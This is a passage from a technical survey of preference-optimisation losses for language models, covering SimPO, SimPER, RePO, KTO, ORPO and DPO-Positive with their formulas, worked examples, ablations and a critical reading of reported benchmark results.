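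*RainbowPO* (Zhao, Winata and colleagues, 2024) tests the components of many variants separately. In its experiments, length normalisation cut the average response length of a DPO-trained Llama 3 8B Instruct model from 2,169 to 1,942. The length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 41.9% to 44.3%, while the raw win rate hardly changed. However, *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026) reports that normalisation significantly lowered scores on MT-Bench and Arena-Hard when added to a loss that weights tokens unequally. It also points out that dividing by length effectively lowers β, so an experiment that adds normalisation without adjusting β changes two things at once.

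The standard DPO loss does not divide by length, although *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) calls the DPO objective inherently length-normalised, yet trains with the separate normalised option. The reference model offsets part of the length effect, because a long response has a low total log-probability under both the policy and the reference model, but differences between the two models still add up over the tokens.

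*BA-DPO* (2026) cites two more methods from 2024 aimed at response length, one called length desensitisation and one that down-samples the KL divergence.

### SimPO's two diagnoses

Meng, Xia and Chen published SimPO two months after R-DPO. Their main complaint was that DPO trains a different quantity from the one used in generation. DPO's score depends on the reference model, which plays no part when the policy generates text. This mismatch concerned them more than length, though people often describe SimPO as a fix for DPO's long responses.

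Suppose the preferred and rejected responses are each 100 tokens long, and the reference model gives them average log-probabilities of −0.9 and −0.6 per token. DPO moves these to −0.85 and −0.65. Summed over the tokens, the log-ratios are now +5 and −5, so the margin is 10, and at β = 0.1 the implied chance that the preferred response wins is 73%. But the policy still assigns a higher probability to the rejected response. Meng and colleagues used this mismatch to explain why DPO left about half of the training pairs misranked.

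*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) reports a similar finding. It followed three models of different sizes through DPO training on Anthropic's data, with three random seeds each. DPO rarely corrected a wrong ranking, and the loss fell mostly because the margin widened on pairs that the model already ranked correctly.

Whether this is a fault depends on what one expects of DPO. With a finite margin, the best policy under a KL penalty may keep a rejected response more likely than the preferred one if the reference model strongly favoured it. Average log-probability is also only loosely linked to generation. Beam search, which keeps several candidate texts and picks among them, commonly ranks them by this average, but Meng and colleagues generated their AlpacaEval responses by sampling, which draws one token at a time and never compares averages across whole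 responses.

The second diagnosis concerns a loss that they considered and rejected. The obvious way to do without a reference model is to score a response by its plain log-probability, summed over tokens. Every token makes this sum more negative, so longer responses score lower. Take a response of 100 tokens with a total log-probability of −80 and one of 300 tokens with a total of −210:

| Response | Sum | Average per token |
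|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens | −80 | −0.8 |
| 300 tokens | −210 | −0.7 |

The sum ranks the short response first, while the average ranks the long one first. If the annotator preferred the long response, a loss on sums has to make up a deficit of 130, most of which comes from length. Meng and colleagues argue that training then artificially inflates the probability of long sequences, which can lead to degenerate text. In DPO the reference model cancels most of this deficit, so removing the reference model creates the problem described in the second diagnosis.

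### The SimPO loss

SimPO uses the average as its score and requires the preferred response to lead by a fixed amount γ:

SimPO loss = −log σ((β/|y_w|) · log π(y_w|x) − (β/|y_l|) · log π(y_l|x) − γ)

The loss has no KL penalty, so β only scales the scores. Meng and colleagues recommend β between 2.0 and 2.5 and γ between 0.5 and 1.5. With β = 2 and γ = 1, the preferred response meets the requirement when its average log-probability is 0.5 higher than the rejected one's, which makes its typical token about 1.65 times as probable. In the example above, the long response's average is only 0.1 higher. The argument of σ is 2 × 0.1 − 1 = −0.8, the loss is 1.17, and the gradient weight is 0.69, so the policy keeps learning from a pair it already ranks correctly.

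The required lead is softer than IPO's target, because SimPO keeps widening the gap slightly even when the preferred response is far ahead.

Two of the four tuned values of γ behind the published results lie outside the recommended range. The values were 1.6 and 0.3 for the two Mistral models and 1.0 and 1.4 for the two Llama 3 models. Dividing γ by β gives the required lead in average log-probability, which ranged from 0.12 to 0.8. In a later run with better preference labels, Meng and colleagues used β = 10 and γ = 3.

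Without a reference model, training took about 20% less time and 10% less memory per GPU than a standard DPO implementation. Meng and colleagues concede that DPO could match the memory saving by running the reference model before training. Dropping the KL penalty also removes the formal protection against drifting from the starting model. They rely on a low learning rate and varied data instead. They measured only a modest KL divergence in their runs, but warn that the policy could in principle reach a low loss while its text degenerates.

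### SimPO's results and response lengths

The reported gains over DPO reach 6.4 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 7.5 points on Arena-Hard. In the table, "Base" models had gone through SFT on public data, and "Instruct" models were finished chat models that generated their own training pairs. The AlpacaEval figures are length-controlled win rates, and the lengths are averages on the same benchmark.

| Starting model | AlpacaEval 2, DPO → SimPO | Arena-Hard, DPO → SimPO | Length, DPO → SimPO |
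|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B Base | 15.1 → 21.5 | 10.4 → 16.6 | 1,477 → 1,868 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 26.8 → 32.1 | 16.3 → 21.0 | 1,808 → 2,193 |
| Llama 3 8B Base | 18.2 → 22.0 | 15.9 → 23.4 | 1,585 → 1,795 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 40.3 → 44.7 | 32.6 → 33.8 | 1,837 → 1,825 |

SimPO's responses were 13% to 26% longer than DPO's for three of the four models. For the fourth, Llama 3 8B Instruct, the lengths were nearly equal, so shorter output cannot explain the 4.4-point gain there. (Another table in the same paper lists DPO's length as 1,883, which makes little difference.) The Mistral Base model's responses averaged 914 before preference training, and SimPO doubled that length.

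Meng and colleagues claim "minimal length exploitation" because SimPO's length-controlled win rate is consistently higher than its raw win rate, which they take to show that the judge was not simply rewarding length. The length-controlled rate is higher for three of the models, but for Mistral Instruct it was 32.1%, below the raw rate of 34.8%. The length-controlled rates do support the narrower claim that SimPO's responses beat DPO's after an adjustment for length.

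Later papers tend to treat SimPO's length normalisation as a direct answer to DPO's length bias. Raheja and Pochhi present it this way, and *SteadyThought* (2026) chose SimPO for the same reason. Dividing by length removes a dependence on length from the score, but a policy trained on that score can still learn to write longer responses if the preference data favours them.

### Which part of SimPO mattered

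Meng and colleagues removed SimPO's length normalisation and its required lead in turn. After readers asked, they also added the same two parts to DPO. These are the length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2:

| Loss | Mistral Base | Mistral Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 15.1 | 26.8 |
| DPO with length normalisation | 21.0 | 21.7 |
| DPO with a required lead γ | 15.2 | 23.0 |
| SimPO | 21.5 | 32.1 |
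| SimPO with γ = 0 | 16.8 | 30.9 |
| SimPO without length normalisation | 11.9 | 19.1 |

SimPO needs length normalisation. Without it, the models performed worse than DPO and produced long, repetitive text. Removing it raised the Mistral Base model's response length on AlpacaEval from 1,868 to 2,345, although the Instruct model's fell slightly. The correlation between a response's length and its average log-probability was 0.82 for SimPO without normalisation, 0.59 for DPO and 0.34 for SimPO with normalisation, which fits the idea that DPO's reference model also partly corrects for length.

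For Mistral Base, length normalisation alone brought DPO within half a point of SimPO. Length-normalised DPO still scores responses against a reference model, so the mismatch between training and generation, the SimPO paper's leading diagnosis, can hardly have been what held DPO back there. For Mistral Instruct, normalisation lowered DPO's score by five points. Meng and colleagues attribute the contrast to the data, since preferred responses were markedly longer than rejected ones in the first dataset and about equally long in the second. If they are right, normalisation corrects a bias in particular datasets, and a developer could check for that bias before choosing a loss.

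The required lead, γ, matters less. Setting it to zero lowered performance by 4.7 points on Mistral Base but only 1.2 on Mistral Instruct, where the standard deviation of the raw win rate was 1.4. As γ increased, the share of held-out pairs that SimPO ranked correctly by average log-probability kept rising, while the win rate rose and then fell. This is awkward for the first diagnosis, that DPO lacked correct ranking, because beyond some point better ranking went with worse responses.

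γ did not help DPO at all because the reference model's gap between the two responses already acts as a required lead, which differs for each pair. SimPO replaces this gap with a constant. In *RainbowPO*, Zhao and colleagues interpreted γ as a stand-in for a reference model and tried blending the constant with the real reference model's gap. The blend raised length-normalised DPO from 44.3% to 47.5% on AlpacaEval 2, and it scored higher than either the constant or the gap alone. This suggests that SimPO lost some useful information by dropping the reference model.

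### What SimPO took from earlier losses

Most of SimPO's parts had already been published. A month before DPO appeared, Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023) scored responses by average log-probability without a reference model in *RRHF*. They wanted a simpler replacement for PPO and made no argument about response length. With a 7-billion-parameter model on Anthropic's data, their method matched PPO's average reward. In 100 comparisons, human raters preferred it 27 times, preferred PPO 25 times and called the rest ties.

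Contrastive Preference Optimization (CPO), designed for machine translation, combined DPO's logistic function with plain summed log-probabilities. The table lists the losses most similar to SimPO among those with no reference model in their ranking term.

| Loss | Date | Score | Function | Required lead | SFT term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RRHF | April 2023 | Average log-probability | Hinge | None | Yes |
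| SLiC-HF | May 2023 | Summed log-probability | Hinge | Yes | Yes |
| CPO | January 2024 | Summed log-probability | Logistic | None | Yes |
| SimPO | May 2024 | Average log-probability | Logistic | Yes | No |

SimPO combines RRHF's score with CPO's function, adds a margin like SLiC-HF's, and drops the SFT term that all three methods used. Meng and colleagues acknowledge the resemblance to RRHF's score and to the target in IPO. They contributed the combination, a reason for it, and evidence that it worked better than related methods on 2024 benchmarks.

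Some papers credit length normalisation to the wrong source. *AlphaPO* (2025) says ORPO introduced it, although RRHF had used it eleven months earlier. *Intelligently Weighting Multiple Reference Models for Direct Preference Optimization of LLMs* (2025) attributes length-normalised DPO to a 2025 paper, although Meng and colleagues had added it to their own paper in July 2024. Zhao and colleagues show that ORPO's preference term is approximately a SimPO loss without γ and with a β that varies from pair to pair, and remark that nobody seemed to have noticed this. Designers working by hand evidently reached similar formulas from different starting points, sometimes without knowing it.

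### Simpler successors

SimPO has one more setting to tune than DPO, and later designers treated this as the next fault to repair. Xiao, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *SimPER*, removed both β and γ:

SimPER loss = −exp(average log π(y_w|x)) + exp(average log π(y_l|x))

Each exponential is the geometric mean of the response's token probabilities, or the inverse of perplexity, a standard measure of how badly a model predicts a text. In the earlier example, the means are 0.497 for the long response and 0.449 for the short one, so the loss is −0.048 if the long one is preferred. The gradient on a rejected response shrinks as the response becomes improbable, whereas SimPO continues to lower its log-probability.

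SimPER's length-controlled win rate was 0.9 to 5.7 points higher than SimPO's for each of the same four starting models. The DPO and SimPO scores are identical to those in Meng and colleagues' table, so they probably come from the earlier runs rather than from new training alongside SimPER. Normalisation was again important, and without it the Llama 3 Base model's GSM8K score fell from 51.0% to 44.3%.

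Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *RePO*, kept γ and removed β. They had noticed that SimPO improved as β rose from 1 to 10, well past the recommended range. As β grows without limit, and with γ rescaled to match, SimPO's gradient weight turns into a switch that is on for pairs below the required lead and off for pairs above it. The resulting loss is a hinge:

RePO loss = max(0, γ − [average log π(y_w|x) − average log π(y_l|x)])

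Wu and colleagues' loss performed about as well as SimPO with a large β, even though more than half of the pairs had no effect on the model by step 400. With γ = 0, the loss is exactly the ranking term Yuan and colleagues published in April 2023. They left out a required lead, the role γ plays here, because it took too long to tune and their results were good without one. Wu and colleagues found their loss highly sensitive to γ.

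## Case histories: losses made to need less data or fewer models

DPO needs preference pairs, a reference model and, in most pipelines, a separate SFT stage beforehand. Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO), from February 2024, works without pairs. Odds Ratio Preference Optimization (ORPO), from March 2024, works without a reference model and merges SFT with preference training. Both losses were designed to remove a requirement rather than to fix a fault already observed in DPO's responses, so they poorly fit the view that each variant patches one failure.

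### Dummy rewards in place of comparisons

Developers can collect a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a single response quickly and cheaply, but comparisons of two responses to the same prompt are scarce. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, asked whether the simpler signal could be enough. Their first evidence came from a variant of PPO that used responses from existing preference datasets instead of generating new ones and scoring them with a reward model. It gave every preferred response a reward of +1 and every rejected one −1, so its loss did not compare two responses to the same prompt.

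Ethayarajh and colleagues trained seven models, from Pythia 1.4B to Llama 30B, and had GPT-4 compare each model's answers with the responses that SFT would have imitated. Their offline PPO did as well as DPO on every model except Llama 30B, where it did much worse. The ties on models of up to 7 billion parameters mean little, because preference training added almost nothing to SFT at those sizes. The method also needed several adjustments to be stable. For example, they let each token's probability range from a quarter to four times its reference value, whereas PPO typically allows about 20% either way. Even with these adjustments, the method remained sensitive to its settings.

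They concluded that good-or-bad labels might be enough if the loss had the right shape, and they looked for that shape in behavioural economics.

### Prospect theory and human-aware losses

Prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979 and extended in 1992, describes how people choose between risky options. People judge an outcome z as a gain or a loss relative to a reference point z₀, such as the money they already have. The theory's value function gives the subjective worth of the outcome:

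v(z) = (z − z₀)^α for a gain, and −λ(z₀ − z)^α for a loss

In Tversky and Kahneman's experiments the median α was 0.88, so each further dollar matters slightly less than the one before. The median λ was 2.25, so a loss hurts more than twice as much as an equal gain pleases, which economists call loss aversion. Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025), in *Humanline*, give the example of a gamble that wins $100 with 80% probability and loses $100 otherwise. The gamble pays $60 on average, but under the function above, with the median values, it is worth as much as a guaranteed $30.

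The full theory also has a weighting function, which describes how people misjudge probabilities. Ethayarajh and colleagues left it out, reasoning that people never see a language model's whole probability distribution.

*KTO: Model Alignment as Prospect Theoretic Optimization* applies the value function v to text by treating a response's log-ratio as the outcome. It calls a loss "human-aware" if it amounts to a weighted average of v(reward − reference point), plus a constant that depends only on the data. DPO qualifies, with the rejected response's reward as the reference point and log σ as the value function. SLiC-HF does not, because the loss still depends on the model when the policy and reference model are identical. The same test would exclude ORPO, SimPO and any other loss without a reference model.

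The definition requires only that v never decrease, so a loss can be "human-aware" without loss aversion, the best-known feature of the theory. In the experiment with seven models, DPO and offline PPO did at least as well at every size as two methods outside the class, but the gap was significant only from 13 billion parameters. With only two methods on each side, the experiment cannot show that membership of the class caused the gap.

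### The KTO loss

KTO trains on single responses that carry the label desirable or undesirable. With r for the log-ratio of a response,

loss for a desirable response = λ_D · [1 − σ(β(r − z₀))]

loss for an undesirable response = λ_U · [1 − σ(β(z₀ − r))]

The logistic function σ replaces Kahneman and Tversky's power function, whose exponent made training numerically unstable. It keeps the S-shape, steepest at the reference point and flatter on either side, and β sets how quickly it flattens.

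The gradient on a response is proportional to σ(z)(1 − σ(z)), where z = β(r − z₀). The table compares this weight for a desirable response with DPO's weight on a pair at the same value of βρ. It omits the factor β, which both weights share, and sets λ_D to 1.

| z | KTO loss | KTO gradient weight | DPO gradient weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 0.993 |
| −2 | 0.881 | 0.105 | 0.881 |
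| 0 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.119 | 0.105 | 0.119 |
| 5 | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.007 |

DPO's gradient is largest on the pairs that the policy gets most wrong, whereas KTO almost stops learning from such examples. This helps if the example is mislabeled, but the policy underfits if the label is right and the example is merely difficult. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend a lower β and more epochs to counter this underfitting.

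The reference point z₀ is meant to be the policy's KL divergence from the reference model, but sampling enough responses to measure it would be slow. So Ethayarajh and colleagues shift the responses in a small batch by one place, so that each prompt is paired with another prompt's response. They average the log-ratios of these mismatched pairs, replace a negative average with zero, and use the result for the whole batch. They avoid the matching responses because annotators have often chosen those as especially good or bad, which makes their log-ratios unrepresentative. They admit that the estimate is biased, but argue that people's reference points would also be biased, towards the responses they have judged recently.

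The intuition for z₀ in the KTO paper is that a policy cannot make progress by bluntly raising the log-ratio of a desirable response, because the KL divergence would rise with it. But the gradient does not include this effect, since KTO treats z₀ as a constant in each training step. A higher z₀ only changes how much weight later examples get.

The shared reference point also takes the place of the prompt-dependent term β log Z(x), which cancels in DPO because responses come in pairs but remains when there is only one response. *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment* (2024) points out that KTO in effect assumes the same Z for every prompt in a batch. Its own method trains a second function alongside the policy to estimate the term for each prompt.

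The weights λ_D and λ_U set how much desirable and undesirable responses count. Both are 1 by default. When there are more examples of one kind than the other, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend choosing the weights so that the total weight on desirable examples is 1 to 1.5 times the total on undesirable ones. With one desirable example for every ten undesirable ones, λ_U would stay at 1 and λ_D would be between 10 and 15.

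KTO does not need paired labels, but it still keeps the reference model in memory, and estimating z₀ requires an extra forward pass. A developer also has to set the two weights and cannot copy DPO's learning rate, because the best rate for KTO is usually 2 to 10 times higher.

### The tests of KTO

Ethayarajh and colleagues expected single labels to be a weaker signal than preference pairs and hoped to compensate with more data. They first tested KTO on the same data as DPO, splitting each preference pair into one desirable and one undesirable response. After SFT, KTO was competitive with DPO from 1.4 to 30 billion parameters. Without SFT, KTO did better than DPO on all three Llama models, significantly so at 7 and 30 billion parameters. The Pythia models showed no significant difference. DPO without SFT produced much longer responses and sometimes invented whole conversations, problems that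 KTO avoided. With KTO, the two larger Llama models did about as well without SFT as with it.

They then took a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model that had already been through SFT and trained it on UltraFeedback for one epoch. The table gives accuracy in percent on GSM8K and on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks.

| Method | GSM8K | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 39.0 | 46.3 |
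| DPO | 40.0 | 44.1 |
| KTO | 53.5 | 52.6 |
| KTO, one response per prompt | 50.0 | 49.9 |
| KTO with z₀ = 0 | 49.5 | 49.0 |
| KTO with DPO's curve, log σ | 42.5 | 43.2 |
| KTO with a straight line | 42.0 | 6.1 |
| KTO with λ_D = 0.5 | 47.0 | 30.5 |

KTO scored 13.5 points higher than DPO on GSM8K, but on TyDi QA, a multilingual question-answering test, it scored 31.2 to DPO's 36.5.

Other runs tested whether KTO still benefited from data that had once been paired. With Llama 7B, Ethayarajh and colleagues discarded up to 90% of the desirable responses and set λ_D to 13.33, and KTO still outperformed DPO. Since they kept all the undesirable responses, the total amount of data fell by 45%. With Mistral 7B and the OpenAssistant dataset, they kept one response per prompt, which removed 72% of the data. GPT-4 preferred this model's answers to the dataset's answers 63.1% of the time, compared with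 60.0% for DPO, a difference within the margin of error. Standard KTO reached 65.2%. The gap between standard KTO and DPO was larger with human raters, at 72.9% and 62.1% over 214 comparisons each.

In all of these runs the good and bad responses came from the same datasets and so answered similar prompts. Real feedback may be split by topic. A chatbot that writes well and programs badly will collect thumbs-up on essays and thumbs-down on code. Jung, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, simulated this split by drawing most good responses from one task and most bad ones from another. When only a quarter of the data came from prompts with both kinds of response, KTO made a 1.6-billion-parameter model worse than its SFT starting point on the task that supplied most of the bad responses. The paper used the same learning rate for all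 methods, which may have hurt KTO's results, but the weakness matters because KTO is mainly used for unpaired feedback.

Ethayarajh and colleagues conclude that no single loss is best everywhere. They recommend KTO when outputs are labeled good or bad, especially if one label is much more common than the other, and when preferences are noisy or contradictory. They expect DPO to do better on clean, consistent preference pairs.

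Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that when preferences contradict each other, KTO sides with the majority in cases where DPO may not. This is a weaker claim than that KTO handles disagreement better. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer response A and 40% prefer B. At β = 0.1, the best DPO policy multiplies the reference model's odds of A over B by about 58, so B stays likelier if the reference model favoured it by more than that ratio. KTO with equal weights keeps raising A relative to B, and with z₀ held fixed the gradient never reaches zero. KTO therefore has no finite target for the margin even when annotators disagree. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues objected to the same behaviour in DPO when annotators agree. Ethayarajh and colleagues warn that siding with the majority conflicts with many theories of fairness.

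### How much work the psychology does

Replacing Kahneman and Tversky's power function with a logistic one affected both numerical stability and how KTO weights extreme examples. The power function grows without limit, and its slope falls so slowly that an outcome 100 units from the reference point would still get 58% of the gradient weight of an outcome one unit away. The logistic function is bounded, so KTO can almost disregard extreme examples. Ethayarajh and colleagues use this property to explain why KTO copes with noise, but it comes from the logistic function and not from prospect theory.

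Loss aversion also disappeared, since the default weights treat gains and losses equally and the recommended rule gives gains more weight, the reverse of the human pattern. The run with λ_D = 0.5 and λ_U = 1 comes closest to Tversky and Kahneman's median loss-aversion estimate of 2.25, and it lost 22 points on BIG-Bench Hard. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest that most benchmarks reward good answers more than they punish bad ones, and that more weight on losses might suit a task such as avoiding toxic text.

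The reference point and the S-shape remain, and the table supports keeping both. Fixing the reference point z₀ at zero lowered KTO's score by about 4 points on each benchmark. Replacing the S-shape with DPO's curve, which has no flat part for badly wrong examples, lowered it by 9 to 11 points, to roughly DPO's level.

Statistics offers a reason for the S-shape that needs no psychology. KTO's function satisfies ℓ(z) + ℓ(−z) = 1. If a share ε of labels is wrong, the average loss is

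(1 − ε)ℓ(z) + εℓ(−z) = (1 − 2ε)ℓ(z) + ε

which has the same minimum as the loss on correct labels for any ε below one half. Losses of this kind were already known in classification, and Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, extended the result to preference pairs. Unlike robust DPO, such a loss needs no estimate of ε.

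Jung and colleagues also explain learning from single labels as ordinary classification. They train the policy's reward to tell good responses from bad ones with cross-entropy, the standard classification loss, and prove that this loss is always larger than DPO's on the same pair. Minimizing it therefore lowers an upper bound on DPO's loss. The bound can be loose. For log-ratios of +2 and −3 at β = 0.1, cross-entropy is 1.15 and DPO's loss is 0.474. To tighten the bound, they subtract a reference point halfway between the average rewards of good and bad responses. With that shift, their classifier performed about as well as DPO, although it uses the log σ curve that did badly inside KTO. The S-shape may therefore matter less when the reference point is chosen differently. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) likewise describes KTO, applied to a simple classifier,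 as a "prospect-theoretic variant of logistic regression".

Ethayarajh and colleagues concede that a function for monetary gambles is "almost certainly different" from the way people judge text. They got a useful formula from the theory, but their results don't show that the formula works because it resembles human judgement.

*Humanline*, by Liu and colleagues, including two of KTO's designers, adds the weighting function that KTO left out. The method rests on the assumption that people misjudge the probabilities of text in the same way as the probabilities of monetary outcomes. In practice, it limits each token's log-ratio, with different limits above and below, and regularly replaces the reference model with a recent copy of the policy. On instruction-following, training on freshly generated responses had given win rates 1.3 to 1.6 times those of training on a fixed dataset. These changes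 closed that gap, though updating the reference model could help for reasons unrelated to perception.

### Why SFT also raises rejected responses

ORPO started from an observed fault in SFT. The SFT loss depends only on the probability of the response the model should imitate, not on that of the response annotators rejected. Because the two responses often share much of their wording, training on one tends to make the other more likely too. In *ORPO*, Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024) trained OPT-350M, a small open model, on only the preferred responses in Anthropic's dialogue data. The log-probabilities of preferred and rejected responses rose together, and some rejected responses ended up more likely than the preferred ones.

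In the usual pipeline, DPO deals with this in a second stage. Hong and colleagues wanted to make that stage unnecessary by adding a mild penalty during SFT. They took the idea from unlikelihood training, which other researchers had used to discourage repetition. Zhao and colleagues observe that ORPO's overall form resembles CPO's. The new part was the use of odds.

### The odds-ratio term

Let P be the geometric mean of a response's token probabilities, the same length-normalised quantity that SimPER uses. The odds are P/(1 − P), and

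ORPO loss = SFT loss − λ · log σ(log[odds(y_w)/odds(y_l)])

This λ has nothing to do with loss aversion. It sets the strength of the penalty relative to SFT.

Suppose P is 0.5 for the preferred response and 0.4 for the rejected one. The ratio of the probabilities is 0.5/0.4 = 1.25. The odds are 1 and 0.667, so the odds ratio is 1.5. If training must raise the ratio to 3 while P for the preferred response stays at 0.5, P for the rejected response must fall to 0.167 with the probability ratio but only to 0.25 with the odds ratio. Hong and colleagues chose the odds ratio because it pushes rejected responses down less. Those responses contain much ordinary, useful text, so pushing them down too hard could make a model degenerate while it is still learning the basic format of its answers.

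The difference between the odds ratio and the probability ratio shrinks when P is small. For probabilities of 0.02 and 0.01, the probability ratio is 2 and the odds ratio is 2.02. Near P = 0.5, using odds has about the same effect as doubling the log-probabilities, so a designer could get part of the benefit from a larger β. Hong and colleagues compared odds ratios only with probability ratios at β = 0.2 and β = 1.

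*ORPO: Monolithic Preference Optimization without Reference Model* compares the probability ratio with the odds ratio in two training runs on UltraFeedback. The probability ratio quickly drove the average log-probability of rejected responses below −4, while the odds ratio did so only after overfitting had set in. The paper does not compare the quality of the responses from the two runs. It also misdescribes the factor 1/(1 − P) in each response's gradient. This factor is 1.1 at P = 0.1 and 10 at P = 0.9, so it amplifies the gradient when P is high, although the paper says it does so when P is low.

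### ORPO's results and its new setting

Hong and colleagues trained three models on UltraFeedback alone. The AlpacaEval 1 benchmark compares a model's responses with those of text-davinci-003, an earlier OpenAI model.

| Model | AlpacaEval 1 | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 2.7B, SFT and DPO | 50.6 | 0.8 |
| Phi-2 2.7B, ORPO | 71.8 | 6.4 |
| Llama 2 Chat 7B | 71.3 | 5.0 |
| Llama 2 7B, ORPO | 81.3 | 9.4 |
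| Zephyr β (Mistral 7B) | 90.6 | 11.0 |
| Mistral 7B, ORPO | 91.4 | 12.2 |

Other developers had trained Llama 2 Chat and Zephyr on different data, so those rows compare whole training recipes rather than losses. ORPO's lead over Zephyr is also close to the standard error of about one point. Only the Phi-2 rows compare ORPO with the researchers' own DPO run, which barely improved on SFT. Their DPO run on Llama 2 produced text that they could not evaluate. Both results suggest that their DPO baseline was poor.

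A more even comparison used three small OPT models, with a reward model as judge. The table shows how often ORPO beat DPO.

| Model | Anthropic's dialogue data | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | 41.7 | 48.8 |
| OPT-350M | 49.4 | 50.5 |
| OPT-1.3B | 70.9 | 57.8 |

ORPO did worse than DPO at the smallest model size and better at the largest. Hong and colleagues see a trend with scale, but three sizes up to 1.3 billion parameters are weak evidence for one. They also trained the two methods differently, running ORPO for up to 10 epochs and DPO for up to three after one epoch of SFT, and chose the best checkpoint in each case. ORPO's answers were more alike than DPO's for the same prompt but more varied across prompts.

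ORPO saves a training stage and the memory for a reference model, and it cuts the forward passes per pair from four to two. It still needs preference pairs. Ethayarajh and colleagues, among others, have run it after a separate SFT stage, which adds back the training stage.

ORPO adds a new setting, λ. Hong and colleagues say that ORPO needs no special hyperparameter, but they set λ to 0.1 for Mistral, 0.2 for Llama 2 and 0.25 for Phi-2, and their tests show that the value matters. On MT-Bench, Mistral did worse on extraction, mathematics and reasoning at λ = 1 than at 0.1, and better on the humanities and role-play.

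The log-probabilities from these Mistral runs fit the original diagnosis poorly. At λ = 0.5, preferred responses became more likely and rejected ones less likely, as intended. At λ = 0.1, which gave the best published scores, rejected responses did not become less likely, so ORPO scored well without reversing the effect it was designed to counter. At λ = 1, both became less likely while the gap between them grew, even though the loss includes an SFT term meant to raise the probability of the preferred response.

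## Case histories: losses made to keep preferred responses likely

The joint fall in ORPO's run at λ = 1 is an example of likelihood displacement, which Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named in *Unintentional Unalignment*. The effect is also common in DPO training, and several groups changed the loss to stop it.

### Two policies with the same loss

In *Rethinking DPO* (2025), Cho, Oh and colleagues consider a reference model that gives the preferred response a probability of 0.40 and the rejected one 0.10. All other possible responses share the remaining 0.50. The table adds two policies that training might reach.

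| Model | Preferred | Rejected | All other responses | Margin ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Policy A | 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 1.61 |
| Policy B | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.79 | 1.61 |

DPO assigns the same loss to policy A, which has learned to write the preferred response, and policy B, which writes it half as often as before and has moved 0.29 of its probability to responses that no annotator compared. The same arithmetic applies to real responses, though their probabilities are far smaller.

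Whether this does harm depends on which responses gain probability. Razin and colleagues call the displacement benign if those responses are as good as the preferred one, for example rewordings of it, and catastrophic if they are much worse. In a run with Pythia 410M, *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) found that probability became concentrated on outputs that already had high probability. Mathematics is risky because the preferred response is often the correct solution and most alternatives are wrong.

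### DPO-Positive

Pal, Karkhanis and colleagues introduced DPO-Positive in *Smaug* (February 2024). They linked the fall in the preferred response's probability to pairs with a small edit distance, where a few changes turn one response into the other. For example, two worked solutions may differ in a single digit. The text before that digit is identical, so its effects on DPO's gradient cancel. The text after it is also identical, but DPO raises its probability after the right digit and lowers it after the wrong one. Because the model represents these two contexts almost identically, lowering the text's probability in the wrong solution can also lower it in the correct one.

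With r_w and r_l for the log-ratios of the preferred and rejected responses,

DPO-Positive loss = −log σ(β[ρ − λ · max(0, −r_w)])

The penalty is zero when the preferred response is at least as likely as under the reference model. Policy A therefore keeps its DPO loss of 0.18 at β = 1. For policy B, r_w is −0.69, and with λ = 5 the loss rises from 0.18 to 2.00, well above the 0.69 at the start of training. Once the preferred response has fallen below its starting probability, the gradient pushes it up 1 + λ times as strongly as it pushes the rejected one down.

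Researchers promoting rival losses have since tested DPO-Positive, with mixed results. In *BPO*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics problems. Its accuracy on five benchmarks averaged 44.9% with DPO-Positive and 41.0% with DPO. On IFEval, Cho and colleagues found a gain of 1.2 points with a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and a loss of 0.3 points with a 7-billion-parameter one.

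Cho and colleagues object that DPO-Positive's penalty only stops the preferred response's probability from falling. A policy can still lower the loss by driving the rejected response's probability towards zero and shifting it to unseen responses. This happened in their toy problem, which had four prompts with four possible responses each, but not when they trained the small Qwen model for 100 epochs on 1% of UltraFeedback. In the Qwen experiment, DPO-Positive made preferred responses more likely, while DPO made them less likely.

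### An added likelihood term

A simpler repair adds the SFT loss on the preferred response. Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, used

loss = DPO loss − α · log π(y_w|x) / |y_w|

They had Llama 2 70B Chat write 30 solutions to each GSM8K training problem and paired those that reached the right answer with those that did not. The table gives accuracy on the test problems.

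| Training | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 55.6 |
| SFT on correct generated solutions | 65.2 |
| DPO | 61.8 |
| DPO after SFT on those solutions | 60.3 |
| DPO with the likelihood term | 73.1 |

During training, the correct solutions lost probability without the term, especially when SFT came first, and gained probability with it. Three more rounds of training, each using new solutions from the latest model, raised accuracy to 81.6%.

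The DPO runs used the same pairs, so this is fairly direct evidence that the term helped. It is less clear that the term helped by preventing displacement, because imitating correct solutions raises accuracy by itself. However, running SFT first and DPO afterwards gave no such gain, so the two signals seem to need to be applied at the same time.

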